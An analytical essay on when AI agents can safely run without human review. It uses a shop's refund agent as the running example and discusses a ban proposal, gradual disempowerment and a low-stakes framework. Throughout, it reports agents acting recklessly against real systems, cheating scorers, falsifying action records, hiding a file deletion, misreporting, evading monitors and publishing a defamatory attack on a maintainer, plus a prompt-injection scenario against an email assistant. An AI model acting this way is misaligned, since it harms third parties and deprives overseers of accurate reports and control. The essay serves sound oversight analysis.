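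Recklessness fits the cases better. Anthropic uses the word for a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. In one set of replays, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. In another set, they told the internal research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. From the point where its target had disappeared, it gave up within four turns every time. The OpenAI agents also started cheating mostly when they had impossible tasks.

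Neither investigation found strong evidence that the agents had hidden aims and used the task as cover for them. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. The OpenAI case looks more sinister because those agents did coordinate, and at least 20% were interested in falsifying the records of their own actions. In small tests, about 7% managed to falsify parts of them. But their reasoning about falsification concerned the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of hiding from people. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. That isn't simple pursuit of the assigned task, but the experiments still served the agents' shared effort to cheat the scorer.

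This evidence doesn't rule out hidden aims. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself involved in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. At Anthropic, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also found weak signs of doubts it hadn't written down, though Anthropic considers those signs inconclusive. Overall, the evidence supports recklessness rather than hidden aims, with biased reasoning that makes the next step look acceptable.

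If the payment company rejects a refund because the customer's card has expired, the shop's agent might look for another way to send the money. The replays suggest that an operator can reduce this kind of recklessness by giving the agent an easy way to set the case aside. They also suggest that an instruction given at the start of a long session may become less effective, which is another reason to set limits at the payment company. Opus 4.7 treated access to a system as permission to use it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns operators against the same mistake, since a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

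Automated reviewers would have caught some of this. Anthropic calculated that the reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A different monitor, which reads records afterwards, flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

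### Cheating on ordinary tasks

In a hacking exercise, a model is told to break into something, so its behavior may be a poor guide to how an agent handles refunds. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more everyday work. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

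GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These rates may be higher than operators would see in practice, because routine work may offer fewer chances to cheat than scenarios built to detect it. But the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so the risk of giving up review depends heavily on the model.

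Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment with 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four of the models cheated more often after a warning.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading what it did. The UK AI Security Institute counted how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests across 475 runs of each model. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute reported that when it asked the models about this, they did not consistently admit what they had tried, and they described it as wrong less than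 half the time.

Small cheats may also be a sign of worse to come, as Cawley (2026) warns in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. One of Anthropic's experiments gives this some support. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the work properly. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested ever did.

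### Whether training is reducing the problem

If training can make a model more likely to overstep, it should also be able to make it less likely. According to The Decoder, the UK institute concluded from its comparison that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains a model, not only on how capable the model is.

Anthropic's results for successive models are encouraging but uneven. One test used a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and another used ordinary programming work that the model couldn't finish without going outside its test environment.

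| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models do much better than the oldest on the programming work, which is closer to what most operators want from an agent. On the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rates or ranking, partly because its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour.

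The hacking results are also hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better in a real system. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its environment was simulated while it was attacking real companies, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how far it would go.

A more controlled experiment gives better evidence that training helps. Anthropic sometimes makes a training task impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Its researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of exercises in respecting boundaries. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the copy with the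 extra training.

While building Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version of the model with an early set of these exercises and one without. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazier, and the version without them scored only slightly worse on the safety tests of the time. Employees also found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

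## The argument that fully autonomous agents should not be built

An operator can't see how a company trained its model, and an operator who doesn't review the agent's actions may discover the effects of that training only after they cause damage. Some researchers conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. The clearest statement of that view is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by four researchers at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents later broke into.

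### From ceding control to a ban

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. As an agent becomes more autonomous, people cede more control to it.
2. The more control people cede, the greater the risk to people.
3. Safety failures make other harms worse, such as breaches of privacy and security.
4. Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. So nobody should develop agents that leave people no control.

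The paper describes how one failure can lead to others. An attacker who hijacks an agent can steal confidential information, then use it to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more victims. Misplaced trust adds to the danger, because people are more likely to believe a wrong answer from a system that is usually right.

The paper illustrates the value of human control with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems, a check that a machine with authority to respond might not have made.

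### What a list of values can show

The researchers collected descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified recurring benefits and harms, sorted them under 14 values, and judged how greater autonomy affects each value.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how greater autonomy affects 14 values. It finds that more autonomy brings more risk for nine of them, including safety, privacy, security and accuracy. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), it finds possible gains as well as losses. For example, an agent that needs less guidance can help its user in more ways, and an accurate one can do more kinds of work.

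A review like this can show that a harm is possible and how it would come about, but not how often it happens or how large it is. The tally of nine against five also doesn't show which side matters more, because inconsistent customer service and loss of life would each count as one entry.

The paper's conclusion that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" also goes further than its own list supports, since it names five values that might gain from more autonomy. Both can be true only if less autonomous agents already deliver those gains and the last step up the scale, where the agent writes and runs new code, adds no clear benefit. The paper discusses that step separately only when it covers risks to accuracy and security, and does not examine whether the step brings further benefits.

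The paper answers two opposing views. One is that there is no need to distinguish degrees of autonomy, and the other is that fully autonomous systems would help people understand human intelligence or solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Neither is the argument for autonomy in low-stakes work, such as a shop owner letting an agent handle £40 refunds without review. The paper's last page makes a more modest claim than its title. It allows that more autonomy can bring "genuine benefits in specific contexts" and calls human judgement essential "particularly for high-stakes decisions".

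### When permissions stay narrow

If the kitchenware shop's owner stops reviewing refunds and changes nothing else, risk rises with autonomy. If the owner used to stop a share *d* of the wrong refunds, expected losses rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*). The increase is 16% for an owner as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, while losses would rise ninefold for one who caught 89% of the wrong refunds.

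The owner could also lower the refund ceiling from £500 to £50, which would cut the largest possible loss on a single refund by 90%. An unreviewed agent with narrow permissions can therefore be much safer than a reviewed one with wide permissions. The premise holds when everything else stays the same, but it is a poor guide for comparing different agents. In the extreme case of autonomous weapons, the danger comes mainly from what the system controls, and Adewumi and colleagues consider such weapons without human oversight an existential threat even at the second of their three levels.

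Defenders of the premise can reply that operators often don't know how wide an agent's permissions are. PocketOS believed that the key its agent found was only for managing web addresses. The paper also warns that permissions that look safe separately can be unsafe together, like the shop agent's access to customer records and to email. These are strong reasons to check an agent's limits before relying on them. They apply less to a limit that somebody else enforces and has tested, such as a payment company's ceiling on refunds.

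### Whether writing code is the right boundary

How much the ban covers depends on what counts as running code "beyond predefined constraints". Read broadly, the phrase includes the coding agents that programmers use every day. But if any set limit is enough to exempt an agent, the ban covers only agents that nobody can confine, which few operators would want anyway.

There is still a good reason to treat code differently. Developers can list everything an agent might do with a fixed set of tools, but an agent that writes programs can make tools that the list doesn't cover. The paper argues that below the top level, developers can prevent some security breaches by blocking an agent's contact with outsiders, but an agent that writes new code can open breaches they didn't foresee. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they turned a shared download system into a message board.

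An operator who lets an agent write code therefore has to limit the files, keys and connections available on the computer where the code runs. With the right limits, the code can do little harm. But the shop's agent can lose money without writing any code. The paper also asks for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits and can't override them. A ban on agents with unverified limits would be easier to defend than a ban on agents that write code.

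### Oversight as the answer to every risk

Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments against full autonomy and reject the idea that their position should expire after some number of years. They have in mind systems that set their own objectives, but several of the arguments also apply to the shop's agent.

The most persuasive arguments against building fully autonomous agents concern faults that testing before launch may not reveal. An attacker can add manipulated examples, sometimes fewer than 50, to a model's training data so that it misbehaves in chosen situations but performs normally in others. Models also learn biases from their data. If a shop's agent had learned to reject complaints written in broken English, it would keep turning those customers away, and no single refusal would look strange. The agent's records might not reveal the bias either, because a model's written reasoning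 can leave out what influenced its choice.

Two other arguments are weaker. Adewumi and colleagues point out that the OECD's count of AI incidents in the news stayed below 100 for about seven years, then climbed past 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it. The count doesn't show that each use became riskier, or that autonomy was the cause. Adewumi and colleagues also want to keep people in oversight jobs even where full automation would be profitable, to give workers time to learn new skills. That may be humane, but the same reasoning would apply even if human reviewers never caught a mistake.

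They then answer six counterarguments. To the claim that people slow down progress, they reply that removing people would leave humans with no meaningful contribution to make. To philosophers who hold that a truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical, they reply that humans are autonomous but have not always acted ethically. To those who think an AI could never rationally change its final goal, they reply that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence and that recent tests suggest AI can do it.

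Adewumi and colleagues' replies about safety matter most for an operator. Developers can try to build friendly AI, but training a model to be helpful can conflict with training it to be harmless. Companies' safety measures don't guarantee safety, although one of Anthropic's methods reportedly cut harmful outputs by 95%. The researchers conclude that people must oversee the system.

Human oversight doesn't guarantee safety either. If a 95% reduction isn't good enough, neither is a reviewer who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. The fair comparison is between how much harm each measure prevents and what its drawbacks are. Adewumi and colleagues also leave the form of oversight to developers and others involved in each use. That is sensible, given how much uses differ, but it leaves open whether the shop's owner has to read individual refunds.

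### When competitors stop reviewing

Competition may force an operator to give up human review even if they want to keep it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that maintain strict oversight to fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, possibly until they can't compete at all. A shop whose owner approves refunds each morning may lose customers to one that lets an AI agent issue refunds overnight and spends nothing on checking them.

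Competition shouldn't lead a company to drop checks that save it more than they cost. But some of the harm from an agent's mistakes falls on other people. Suppose a harmful action costs the company *F* and everyone else *E*. The company gains from a check costing *c* only when *c* < *d* × *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance that an action is harmful and *d* is the chance that the check stops a harmful action. Society gains whenever *c* < *d* × *p* × (*F* + *E*).

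If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and each harmful action costs the company $2,000 and other people $8,000, a five-second check that catches 13.6% of harmful actions prevents an average of 13.6 cents of harm. The check costs 8.3 cents, but only 2.7 cents of the prevented harm would have fallen on the company. A company that considers only its own costs will drop the check, and a more conscientious one that keeps it will have higher costs than its rivals.

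Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will also shape the agents themselves. Natural selection needs three conditions, none of which requires biology: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some must spread faster than others. AI agents plausibly meet all three, because companies use different agents, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever works.

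Suppose half of all agents run without review, and in each round of copying they spread 10% faster than the rest. After ten rounds they make up 72% of the total, and after twenty 87%, without anyone deciding to end review. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour agents with looser rules. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Hendrycks calls the agents this process would produce "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

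Hendrycks also describes how checks might disappear inside a single company. People review an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years of finding nothing to correct, even though they may have missed mistakes.

Businesses seem to have given AI freedom before they were satisfied with their controls. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. Over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. This fits the argument but doesn't show that competition was the cause. But the surveys Plumb reported found businesses becoming more hesitant to let agents change live systems without human review, even as they kept investing in tools to judge whether agents are reliable. If unreviewed agents cause expensive failures, the 10% advantage in the example could become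 a disadvantage.

### Wild animals and domestic ones

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfish agents would follow. In the wild, whatever reproduces best survives, but a breeder chooses which animals reproduce and may choose the gentle ones. People likewise decide which AI systems to copy and can foresee some effects of changing them, so even ruthless competition between companies could produce obedient agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly holds that selecting AI for usefulness makes it submissive and inclined to flatter. Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

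The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison between AI and farm animals too reassuring. Breeders selected animals for traits such as fur and milk, while developers are selecting AI for intelligence, which may make it harder to control. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs now play far better than the best humans and are no harder to control than before. But chess programs are easy to control because they can only choose chess moves. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

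The domestication argument is a good reply to the prediction that agents will come to seek dominance, but it is less reassuring about giving up review, because breeders can select only for traits they can observe. An operator who never examines an agent's decisions will choose between agents by whatever results come to light, and Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful can help an agent spread. Developers can partly compensate with their own tests. Boudry says AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, which is how domestication should work. But somebody has to find the behaviour first, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its models' break-ins.

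### Losing control without a failure

Kulveit and colleagues' larger argument applies even if agents are unselfish and obedient. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to pay for labour, and governments rely on their citizens' taxes and cooperation. If AI does most of the work, people lose the influence that this dependence gave them.

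Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against rules that would protect those workers. People who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to learn it, so fewer people would be able to check the AI's work. Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way even if every agent did what its operator asked. Human reviewers might be unable to prevent this, because there might be no bad action for them to refuse.

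*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the gradual disempowerment paper, objects that people would still own the companies and the AI. An owner could let agents earn money with no oversight and still keep the profits. On this view, wealth and power would probably end up with a small group, but somebody would still be in charge. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They add that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, and that handing decisions to trustworthy AI might lead to better decisions.

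Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that might correct it, such as people protesting, organising and changing their minds. Kulveit and colleagues consider some corrections but doubt that they would last. For instance, if governments supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, those people would rely on the state, but the state would no longer need them.

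Both replies weaken the claim that the process can't be stopped. But the first does little to reassure anyone outside the small group, and the second relies on people noticing in time.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, their argument gives the owner of one kitchenware shop little reason to review refunds, because a single shop's choice won't affect the outcome. It instead supports collective measures, and they suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in particular areas, and measuring how much money AI spends unsupervised. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with its cost. People would have an especially strong incentive to evade a ban on all unreviewed agents, because it would also cover work where review costs more than it saves.

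### If people review badly

The claim that semi-autonomous agents are safer depends on how people use the control they keep. Anthropic's testers had that control and seldom used it. A reviewer can also have the final say but little influence. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter who chooses from a shortlist that an AI has drawn up. The recruiter makes the decision, but may never look at the applicants the AI left out.

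Two researchers behind the proposed ban, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, now accept much of this criticism. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build agents hinders oversight, and that long use of AI erodes the skills oversight requires. To improve review, they propose that developers give the needs of the people overseeing an agent as much priority as the agent's capabilities, and that organisations adopt routines to maintain those people's skills.

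This is the best defence of the premise, because on this view poor results are evidence of badly designed review. The false missile alarm supports it, since the people on duty could compare several warning systems, whereas a programmer approving a command may see only the command. With better evidence and more time, the programmer might do much better.

The defence also limits what its supporters can claim. If only well-designed review makes an agent safer, then adding an approval button to a dangerous agent doesn't make it acceptable, and may make matters worse if it leads people to trust the agent more. Good review also takes time. An operator can make time to check independent evidence and decide without rushing before an agent deletes a live database, but probably not before each of forty small refunds a day.

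## What makes a domain low-stakes

The size of each refund only partly determines whether issuing forty small refunds a day is low-stakes work. The agent at PocketOS was doing a routine job in a test system when it deleted the live database. An operator who wants to give up human review needs a definition of "low-stakes" that they can apply before anything goes wrong.

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, people can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

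Christiano's purpose was to divide the problem of making AI systems do what people intend into parts that researchers could work on separately, not to advise businesses on what to automate. One part is finding a good training objective. Another is making sure that the system never does something disastrous in a situation its training didn't cover. When stakes are low, developers can mostly set aside the second part, because they can train the system on the decisions that come up. Suppose the kitchenware shop starts selling glass lamps, and the agent misjudges the first few claims for broken ones. The owner loses perhaps £100 before correcting it, and doesn't need to have foreseen the problem.

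### How much damage comes before the correction

Christiano also gives a formal version. A system makes *T* decisions one after another. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the outcome, and let *k* be the delay before the system can learn from a decision, counted in further decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that always does what people intend, to be no more than a constant multiple of

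ρ × *k* × √*T*

The product ρ*k* is the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. The bound is useful only if that damage is small compared with everything at stake. Because of the square root, four times as many decisions produce only twice the shortfall, so the average decision gets better over time. That improvement comes entirely from correction, because if nobody found the errors, the shortfall would grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

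Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler models than neural networks, and Christiano argues less formally that something similar should hold for neural networks too. An operator can use ρ*k* without settling whether it does. With a £50 ceiling on each refund and 42 refunds a week, a shop owner who checks the accounts every Friday could lose up to £2,100 before noticing a problem. A £200 daily limit would reduce that maximum to £1,400.

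Christiano judges the harm of a decision by everything that follows from it, even if every later decision is perfect. Sending an email that gives away a password is therefore a very harmful decision, even if it does no immediate damage. Christiano also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. For an operator, the equivalent assumption is that the agent can't interfere with whatever would reveal its mistakes.

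### Six tests for an operator

These ideas lead to five practical tests, and the sixth in the table below covers something that Christiano's bound leaves out.

| Test | What the operator has to establish | The shop's refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss per error | The worst single action costs little, as well as the typical one | Passes for refunds, with a £50 ceiling |
| Reversibility | Someone can undo the action cheaply | Passes for refunds wrongly refused, but often fails for those wrongly paid |
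| Quick detection | Someone who can stop the agent soon learns of its errors | Passes only if wrong payments show up as well as wrong refusals |
| A limit on the total | A control outside the agent stops the losses at a fixed amount | Passes with a £200 daily limit |
| Authority confined to the task | The agent can't use its access for anything else | Fails while it can send customer records to any address |
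| No harm to people who didn't agree to the risk | The operator, or someone who accepted the risk, bears the losses | Passes for overpayments, which cost the owner, but not for a leak of customer records |

Quick detection is the hardest of these for a fully autonomous agent, because its operator has given up human review, the most obvious way to find errors. The operator must rely on other signals, such as complaints, bank totals and automatic alarms, and some errors produce none. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses will probably write again, but one who receives £40 by mistake may keep quiet. The operator could compare total refunds with the value of goods reported broken, which would reveal a pattern without anyone reading individual decisions.

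The sixth test is necessary because Christiano's bound adds all losses together, whoever suffers them. A small total can still fall on someone who gains nothing from the agent. Willison (2026) quotes an example from August of an agent trying to get its user into a gym class in Australia. The booking site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tried cancelling the place of the person at the front of the waiting list, succeeded, and told its user, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." Hardly anyone would call the loss of one place in a queue high-stakes, but the person who lost it hadn't agreed to let someone else's agent experiment on their booking.

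### Working out the exposure

For work made up of many similar decisions, an operator can combine several of the tests in one figure:

exposure = errors per day × days until noticed × loss per error

Suppose an agent answers 2,000 emails a day for a company and gets 1% of them wrong, perhaps by promising vouchers that customers aren't due. If each error costs $20 on average and the company takes five days to notice, 20 errors a day add up to 100 errors and an exposure of $2,000. Exposure measures how much the company can lose before anyone notices the errors, whereas the formula for the cost of review shows whether checking one action is worthwhile.

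| Company notices after | Errors by then | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | $400 |
| 5 days | 100 | $2,000 |
| 30 days | 600 | $12,000 |
| 90 days | 1,800 | $36,000 |
| 1 year | 7,300 | $146,000 |

If the company can comfortably absorb a loss of $5,000, this work is low-stakes as long as the company notices errors within twelve days. If it takes longer, the stakes are higher, even though the agent and the emails are the same. A company could therefore lower the stakes just by totalling the vouchers every evening instead of waiting for the quarterly accounts.

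The delay can also make each error more harmful. A company that spots a wrong delivery date the next morning has to apologize, but if nobody notices for a month, it may lose the customer. If the harm from an error grows in proportion to its age, doubling the delay quadruples the total harm, because twice as many errors each do twice the damage.

A more accurate agent may reduce the losses from a repeated mistake less than its operator expects. Suppose the company learns of the voucher mistake only when someone reports it, and one error in a hundred leads to a report. On average, the agent will make 100 errors, costing $2,000, before the first report. At 20 errors a day, that takes five days. With a better model that makes only two a day, it takes fifty days, but the company still loses $2,000 before it finds out. Losing the money more slowly has some value, but to lose less before finding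 out, the company has to make each error easier to notice or less expensive.

The formula also relies on an average, which can look low even when a rare error would be disastrous. If one error in a thousand costs $100,000, perhaps because the agent sends a confidential contract to a competitor, the average cost of an error rises from $20 to about $120 and the five-day exposure to about $12,000. But any given five days has a 90% chance of passing without such an error, so the company could go for weeks believing that its errors cost $20 on average. The first test therefore concerns the worst action the agent could take.

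The error rate could also rise above 1%, and the company can't rule that out by measuring how the agent performs in an ordinary week. If an attacker or a bad update made every reply wrong, the company could lose $200,000 in five days, unless a daily limit on vouchers capped the loss.

### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent doing work its operator considered harmless publicly attacked a stranger, Scott Shambaugh. The agent had been offering small fixes to matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who decide which changes to accept. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) explains that the project had received so much poor AI-generated code that it required a person who understood the change to be involved in every contribution.

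The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. It picked a minor speed improvement that the project had labelled as a good task for newcomers, according to Willison (2026). *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog dated 10 February, describes the first attempt. The agent replaced one function in all 52 places it appeared, across 20 files, and the project's automated tests failed almost immediately. It then reduced the change to three places where the replacement was safe, and measured a 36% speedup.

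Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the task was for human contributors. The agent's log for the next day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists its response under the heading "Counterattack". The agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found similar speed improvements. It wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy and insecurity, published it on its blog, and linked to it under the closed request. According to the log, all this happened within about two hours of the submission. The post ran to 1,100 words and, according to Shambaugh, presented invented details as fact.

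The agent later published an apology, but it left the attack online and kept sending changes to other projects. Shambaugh collected the agent's public activity records for a follow-up post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces. The records show that the agent was active continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and posted the attack about eight hours in.

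#### What the operator expected

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement in a further post in the AI Incident Database. In it, the operator describes telling the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it often. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out and, on hearing of the complaints, told the agent to act more professionally.

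The operator had thought mainly about the risks to themselves. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, so it couldn't leak their personal data. They believed the worst outcome for anyone else was that a project would close the agent's request and block its account.

That would have been roughly right for an agent that could only submit code, though even a closed request takes up somebody's time. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* describes how its author left an agent working on two of their own projects during a cruise and came home to more than 120 requests containing about five distinct sets of changes. Reviewing them took a morning. That was acceptable for someone who had started the agent and owned the projects, but Matplotlib's volunteers had done neither, and many projects are in the same position. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*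 describes maintainers adopting new ways to sort submissions because contributing has become so easy.

But Rathbun could also search the web for information about people, publish what it wrote and comment under its own name. Its personality file included instructions not to stand down and to push back against people who tried to intimidate it, along with an invitation to rewrite the file. The operator couldn't say when some of the combative lines had appeared. The worst thing the agent could do was defame someone, so the work failed the first test before the agent had submitted any code. It didn't need that ability to fix bugs.

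#### Who wrote the attack, and how much harm it did

The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. Willison thought the agent could well have done it unprompted, but pointed out that an operator can easily prompt a bot into this kind of behaviour. The 59 hours of activity make it likely that software was doing the work, but someone could still have given it instructions along the way.

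Whether the model chose to attack or the operator ordered it matters less for judging the stakes than for estimating how often unsupervised agents choose to attack people. The model's permissions let it attack on its own, and would also have made an attack ordered by the operator quick and hard to trace. A single disputed incident is poor evidence of how often agents choose to attack anyway.

Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual, but also reported being unusually well prepared for it because of having already removed personal information from data brokers' files and having hours free that day to write a public reply. Even so, about a quarter of the people commenting on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder. Someone with less time or something to hide might have suffered much more, so the limited harm in this case doesn't make the work low-stakes.

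The incident also shows a weakness in the exposure formula. Shambaugh knew about the attack almost at once but couldn't stop the agent or find out who ran it. The operator could have stopped it but left it running for six days after the attack. "Days until noticed" therefore has to mean days until someone with the power to stop the agent does so. In this case, even stopping it immediately would not have prevented the harm, because other people had already read the post.

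### An inbox that opens other accounts

An email assistant can fail the same tests even with ordinary tools. Suppose it answers 50 messages a day for one person and gets 1% wrong. If each error costs $20 and the person notices within two days, the exposure is $20.

Most websites, however, let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so whoever controls the inbox can take over shopping accounts, cloud storage and perhaps a bank account. If a hidden instruction in one message causes the assistant to forward a reset link, an attacker gains an account that the user never connected to the assistant. If the chance of this is one in 100,000 per email and the average loss is $30,000, it adds $30 to the exposure over the same two days. That is more than all the ordinary mistakes combined, and it would come as a single large loss.

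The assistant may also control how its user would learn of a problem. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a security researcher, O'Reilly, found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed to the internet. An intruder could read months of private messages from every connected service, and could change what the owner saw by filtering out messages or rewriting the agent's replies. Similarly, someone who took over an email assistant could hide the bank's warning about a new password, and the user might then take two months to notice instead of two days.

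The owner can remove much of this risk without changing the assistant's job. Password resets can go to a second email address that the assistant can't read, and important accounts can require a code from a separate device. If the assistant can draft replies but can't send or forward anything, a hidden instruction can do less damage, although the user then has to approve each reply. Once the reset emails are out of reach, the remaining risk depends on what else is in the inbox, which could be anything from a shopping list to a company's legal correspondence.

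### Small errors that fall on the same people

A refund agent can stay within its permissions and still do more harm than the total money lost suggests. If a large retailer receives 1,000 valid refund claims a week, averaging £20 each, and its agent wrongly refuses ten of them (1%), customers lose £200 a week. The retailer can repay all of it once it finds the mistakes.

If those ten refusals fall at random, each customer runs a 1% risk. But if they all fall on the 50 customers a week who write in poor English, one in five of those customers loses money they are owed, and no other customers do. The exposure formula gives the same result in both cases because it adds up losses regardless of who bears them.

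The delay used in the formula may also be too short. If one wronged customer in ten usually complains successfully, the retailer will learn of the problem after an average of ten errors, or one week. People who struggle with the language may find it harder to complain, particularly if the same agent reads the complaints. If only one in fifty succeeds, the first complaint arrives after about five weeks, and the exposure rises from £200 to £1,000.

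A manager who read a random tenth of the retailer's decisions would see about one of the bad refusals a week and could easily take it for an isolated slip. Christiano warns of a similar problem on a much larger scale, where a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people can't understand, even if no single decision matters much.

Comparing refusal rates between groups would reveal the pattern much faster. A rate of 20% for one set of customers and almost zero for the rest would stand out in the first week's figures. Nobody would need to read individual decisions, so the agent could remain fully autonomous. However, the retailer would have to know which groups to compare, and it may not record anything that identifies them. Until the retailer has a check like this, it shouldn't count the work as low-stakes, however small the sums. Customers may accept occasional mistakes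 from any shop, but not a one-in-five chance of losing their money because of how they write.

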